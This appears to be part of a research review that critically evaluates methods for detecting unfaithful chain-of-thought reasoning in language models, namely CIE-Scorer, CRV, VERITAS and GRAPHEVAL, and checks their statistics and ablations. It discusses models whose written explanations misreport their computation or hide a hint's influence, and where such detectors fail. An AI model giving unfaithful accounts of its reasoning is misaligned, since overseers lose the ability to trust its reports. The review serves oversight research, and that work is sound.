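CIE-Scorer outperforms every other method listed in its paper, but the paper leaves out Faithful-Judge. The only language-model judge it includes, under the name BiGGen, has the same four F1 scores as Step-Judge, which checks each step for errors and did worse than Faithful-Judge on most of the benchmark. Faithful-Judge's F1 is 17 points higher than CIE-Scorer's on Logic-QA, 5 points lower on AQuA, and within 2 points on the other datasets. Its accuracy is higher than CIE-Scorer's on both Logic-QA (73.6%) and AQuA (82.0%). Faithful-Judge has an advantage because its instructions describe the same two kinds of unfaithfulness that the experts were looking for.

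The paper reports that CIE-Scorer improves accuracy on AQuA by 5.4 points, but its table lists the best competing method at 73.7%, which makes the gain 3.3 points. The 5.4-point figure is the gain over a different method, listed at 71.6%, that adds mistakes to a reasoning chain and checks whether the answer changes. Shen and colleagues had reported 81.6% for that method, which would put CIE-Scorer 4.6 points behind it.

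The higher accuracy figure is probably correct. The method's F1 was 66.7, which means that it correctly flagged as many chains as unfaithful as it misjudged. At 71.6% accuracy, each group would make up 28.4% of the chains, but the experts had called only 22.0% of Llama's AQuA chains unfaithful.

The same reasoning raises a problem for CIE-Scorer. If a method misjudges a share $e$ of the chains and has an F1 of $F$, the share it correctly flags as unfaithful is

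$$\frac{eF}{2(1-F)}.$$

On AQuA, $e$ is 0.23 and $F$ is 0.728, which gives 31%, again more than the 22% of chains in the full set that are unfaithful. CIE-Scorer's test chains must have included a higher share of unfaithful ones than the full set, or the researchers calculated F1 differently, so its accuracy is hard to compare with figures from the original benchmark. On the full set of Llama's AQuA chains, a detector that always answered "faithful" would be right 78% of the time.

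The samples are also small. No dataset has more than about 100 questions, and the researchers had to divide Llama's chains between training, validation and testing. Even with 100 test chains, an accuracy of 77% would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a gain of 3.3 points on one dataset is weak evidence of improvement. The gains of 10 and 11.5 points on TruthfulQA and Logic-QA are more convincing.

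### What happens without each part

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Their table of these results appears to swap the AQuA and HLE-Bio columns. The dataset names below follow the main results, which are more likely to be labeled correctly because the paper's comparison of running times also implies an F1 of 72.8 on AQuA.

| Dataset (accuracy / F1) | Full method | Tokens chosen by uncertainty only | Tokens chosen by necessity only | No arrows for sentence order | No arrows for similarity | No graph network |
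|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-QA | 69.0 / 60.8 | 58.0 / 59.8 | 61.0 / 58.7 | 63.0 / 51.8 | 65.0 / 53.7 | 60.0 / 58.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0 / 71.5 | 70.0 / 57.3 | 68.0 / 62.5 | 75.0 / 66.7 | 74.0 / 68.1 | 67.0 / 63.1 |
| AQuA | 77.0 / 72.2 | 75.0 / 62.2 | 74.0 / 70.7 | 69.0 / 65.4 | 73.0 / 65.0 | 64.0 / 65.7 |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0 / 79.7 | 59.0 / 52.9 | 73.0 / 57.1 | 75.0 / 64.2 | 69.0 / 70.3 | 71.0 / 58.6 |

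(The full method's F1 on AQuA is 72.2 here and 72.8 in the main results.)

Every part of the method seems to help. Removing the graph network lowers average accuracy from 75.5% to 65.5%. Removing the similarity arrows lowers it only to 70.3%, even though the two graphs then have identical arrows, each running from one sentence to the next, and can differ only in their features. Most of what the method detects therefore seems to come from the features of individual sentences rather than the structure connecting them.

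A more important missing test is whether the distance depends on the circuits at all. Because the researchers train both networks on the labels, the distance could predict the labels from the sentences alone. Suppose the graph network gave every circuit the same features, and the adaptor gave those features to sentences that look faithful and different ones to sentences that look unfaithful. The distance would then be small for faithful chains and large for unfaithful ones, even though the internal graph contained no information about the computation.

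The drop without the graph network suggests that this is only part of the explanation. A direct test would pair each chain with the circuits of another chain of the same length. If the method measures how well a chain matches its own circuits, its accuracy should fall sharply.

### Two kinds of mismatch

The researchers then split the distance into a part that comes from features and a part that comes from arrows. They correlated each part with the two types of unfaithfulness that the experts had recorded:

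| Type of unfaithfulness | Correlation with feature mismatch | Correlation with structural mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Spurious reasoning chain | 0.24 | 0.61 |

This is the most interesting evidence for the method, because the training loss doesn't use the types. The researchers think that post-hoc steps lack support inside the model and that spurious chains break the dependencies between steps.

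The text alone might also explain part of the pattern. If a chain skips a step or includes irrelevant material, neighbouring sentences probably resemble each other less, which changes the similarity arrows in the external graph regardless of what the model computed. The experts looked for these same flaws when they identified spurious chains.

The size of the structural mismatch is harder to explain. If the arrows leaving each sentence add up to at most 1, the structural part of the distance between two graphs of $T$ sentences can't exceed

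$$\frac{2(T-1)}{T^2}.$$

This limit is 0.32 for five sentences and 0.22 for eight. The paper reports an average of 0.35 for spurious chains on AQuA, which is possible only if most of them were very short. The four examples that Shen and colleagues printed from other datasets have six to eight steps, so they may have rescaled the values. Because of the limit, the structural part also tends to shrink as chains get longer, but the threshold for calling a chain unfaithful stays the same.

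The method had mixed results on new subjects. A detector trained on HLE-Bio did slightly better on Logic-QA than one trained on Logic-QA, with 1.04 times its F1. But most transfers to or from AQuA achieved less than half the usual F1. A general measure of whether explanations match computations should not depend so heavily on the subject.

### CIE-Scorer against the criteria

CIE-Scorer takes its internal nodes from the written sentences, so it can't show that an explanation leaves out an important cause. A sentence is a natural unit when the model reasons by writing, and a computation that the model never mentions may still affect the circuit of a nearby sentence. But if CIE-Scorer were applied to Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, it would automatically create a node for the sentence about carrying the 1 and none for the estimate of the answer's size, which the explanation doesn't mention.

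The arrows are further from meeting the criteria. They represent order and similarity, so one sentence can have a strong arrow to another because both mention triangles. The arrows all point forward, which is reasonable because later text can't influence earlier text. The traced circuits can't supply the missing causal links because, according to the paper's formula, the tracer processes the question and one sentence at a time, and its sources must be selected tokens in that sentence. For "the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30", the circuit could show that the 13 in this sentence contributed to the 30, but not that the 13 came from an earlier line.

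Tracing the explanation's own tokens makes sense for a chain of thought, because the model may do its reasoning as it writes. This is how Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude had worked backwards from a suggested answer to get a cosine of 0.8. But they traced the influence back to the prompt, which CIE-Scorer excludes as a source. CIE-Scorer might still detect features for dividing by 5 at the selected tokens. When the model writes an explanation after answering, the circuits would mainly show how it wrote the explanation, and the computation to compare the explanation with would be in an earlier forward pass.

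The "external" graph's features are activations inside the model, so the graph isn't purely external. The best argument for using activations is that they capture how the model represents a sentence's meaning in context, so no second model has to interpret the text. However, they can also contain information that the sentence leaves out. If a hidden hint affects both the circuit and the layer-15 activations, it could make the graphs more alike, and the method might miss the influence it is meant to detect. The features also don't separate what a sentence asserts from what it only mentions.

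Without the human labels, the researchers would have no obvious way to compare circuits with activations, so some training is probably unavoidable. But CIE-Scorer learns to reproduce those labels, which describe the text. Training it on small models whose algorithms are known would better test whether the distance can measure faithfulness.

### Reading correctness from the internal graph

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) uses only a graph of the model's internal computation to predict whether a written reasoning step is correct. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and traced an attribution graph for each step. They then trained a classifier on statistics of these graphs, such as the number of active features, the strength of their activity and the density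 of connections.

AUROC is the chance that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | CRV | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 70.2% | 62.6% |

These are large improvements, but the classifier would still raise many false alarms. When it is set to catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, it also flags 37% of the correct steps. Only 1.2% of the steps are wrong, so in 1,000 steps it would catch about 11 of the 12 errors and wrongly flag about 366 correct steps.

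On arithmetic, the shape of the graph also mattered less than the activity and influence of individual nodes. Removing the statistics about connections and paths lowered the AUROC from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing those about individual nodes lowered it to 88.3%. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on word problems, and one trained on true-or-false expressions scored 44.4%, which is worse than guessing.

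Some of the signal exists before the model writes the step, so the classifier isn't just reacting to a mistake already in the text. Zhao and colleagues normally trace from a step's last token. When they traced from the last token before the step instead, the classifier's AUROC fell to 86.0% on arithmetic but stayed at about 70% on word problems.

An example from Zhao and colleagues shows why correctness is a poor substitute for faithfulness. Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After adding 5 and 9, it multiplied 14 by 7 too early and wrote 98. They found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. CRV correctly flagged the original step as an error. But the model wrote a multiplication because a multiplication feature was active, so the wrong step seems to have been a fairly faithful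 report of what it was doing.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, found a similar link between structure and correctness when a model answers questions using retrieved documents. They compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three datasets. The attribution graphs of correct answers had longer paths and denser connections, and depended less on a single central node. This structure is a kind of systematicity in the computation, but it doesn't show that an explanation of the answer would be true.

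In the CIE-Scorer experiments, the researchers retrained CRV to detect unfaithful chains. CRV reached 68% accuracy on TruthfulQA and 63% on AQuA, compared with 78% and 77% for CIE-Scorer. It ran out of memory on the other two datasets. Adding the external graph may help, but the two methods also select tokens and encode circuits differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the graph's effect.

### Following a chain through the layers

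In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, introduced VERITAS, which follows how a model's internal states change across its layers and over the course of a chain. It translates these states into words with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For a state $h$ at layer $\ell$, the lens calculates

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big),$$

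where $J_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final layer, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation, and $W_U$ converts final states into scores for words. The softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The result shows which words the state makes the model more likely to produce.

Wang and colleagues divide each chain into fifths. For each layer and each fifth, they subtract the average state in unfaithful chains from the average in faithful chains for the same questions, and select the words that best match the difference. On one dataset, the selected words included "text", "provided" and "assess". VERITAS then measures how strongly a new chain's states match the words, where the matches occur and how they change. A simple classifier uses these measurements to predict the label.

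They tested it on FaithCoT-Bench and on BonaFide, a set of 1,016 chains of thought in which a model had followed a misleading hint. A BonaFide chain is labeled faithful only if it acknowledges the hint. This label has a firmer basis than an expert's impression of the text, although Zaman and Srivastava would call some of the chains labeled unfaithful incomplete instead.

The results are in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so a method that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. Across the five datasets, VERITAS averaged 0.749 with states from Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with states from Llama 3.1 8B. The best competing method for each model averaged 0.655 and 0.644, respectively. VERITAS scored highest on BonaFide (0.852 and 0.884) and lowest on HLE-Bio (0.641 and 0.621).

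These internal states often don't belong to the model that wrote the chain. Wang and colleagues feed existing chains through Qwen3 or Llama and record that model's states. Qwen3-4B wrote none of the chains in FaithCoT-Bench, yet its average there was 0.72, slightly above Llama's 0.70. Its states can't have come from the computation that produced the chains, so they must reflect something in the text, which is unsurprising when the labels also come from the text. CIE-Scorer may benefit from the same information, even though it uses the states of the model that wrote the chain.

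Wang and colleagues compare internal and written trajectories, but only as an illustration on TruthfulQA. They convert the words of each fifth of the chain into the same format as the internal states and plot both over time. The two curves have more similar trends in faithful chains, especially towards the end. This is suggestive, but the classifier doesn't use the comparison, so the accuracy figures provide no evidence that the comparison works.

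### Agreement between written chains

*GRAPHEVAL* (Revalor, Quer and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations only with each other. A model answers the same question 20 times and must list the earlier steps that each step depends on. GPT-4o splits the steps into simple facts, and each chain of steps becomes a graph of facts and stated dependencies.

To compare two graphs, GRAPHEVAL matches facts one-to-one by similarity and matches arrows separately. This gives a normalised edit distance $g$. With $c$ as the similarity of the two conclusions, the overall distance is

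$$d = 1 - \big(0.4\,c + 0.6\,e^{-5g^2}\big).$$

If $g$ is 0.18 and $c$ is 0.98, the distance is about 0.10. The coherence score is $1/(1+\bar d)$, where $\bar d$ is the average distance over all pairs, so an average of 0.25 gives a coherence of 0.8.

GRAPHEVAL matches facts one to one, much as structure-mapping does, but it drops parallel connectivity, so matched arrows don't have to join matched facts. Revalor and colleagues chose this to avoid penalising chains that express equivalent facts differently. But every arrow has the same weight, so the arrow cost depends only on how many arrows each graph has. Someone could rewire most of the reasoning without changing the distance, as long as the number of arrows and the concluding facts stayed the same.

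Revalor and colleagues correlated incoherence (1 minus the coherence score) with the results of a faithfulness test that cuts the reasoning chain short and checks whether the model already gives its final answer. The correlation should be negative if incoherent reasoning is less faithful, and it was for 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The strongest correlation was −0.54, for DeepSeek R1 on competition mathematics, but the median was only about −0.15, or roughly 2% of the variation. Coherence therefore predicts faithfulness only weakly on most of these tasks.

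A model can also repeat the same false explanation every time. When Revalor and colleagues replaced all the chains for each question with near-copies of one chain, coherence rose to between 0.88 and 0.92 on every dataset, regardless of that chain's content.

### Metrics and criteria

The table below compares these methods with some from earlier sections. "Yes" means the method tests the criterion directly, and "partly" means it does so only in some cases or with extra information. "Given" means the method fixes the match in advance, so the explanation can't fail. The first three rows apply only if researchers already have a sound causal description of the model.

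| Method | Steps have counterparts | Counterparts don't overlap | Dependences are causal | Functions are right | Stated causes affect the answer | Predicts new interventions | No major cause is missing | Complete routes count more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange interventions that also check intermediate values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Structure-mapping score with fixed correspondences | Given | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
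| Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Matton and colleagues' concept score | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CIE-Scorer | Given | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| CRV, VERITAS and GRAPHEVAL | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
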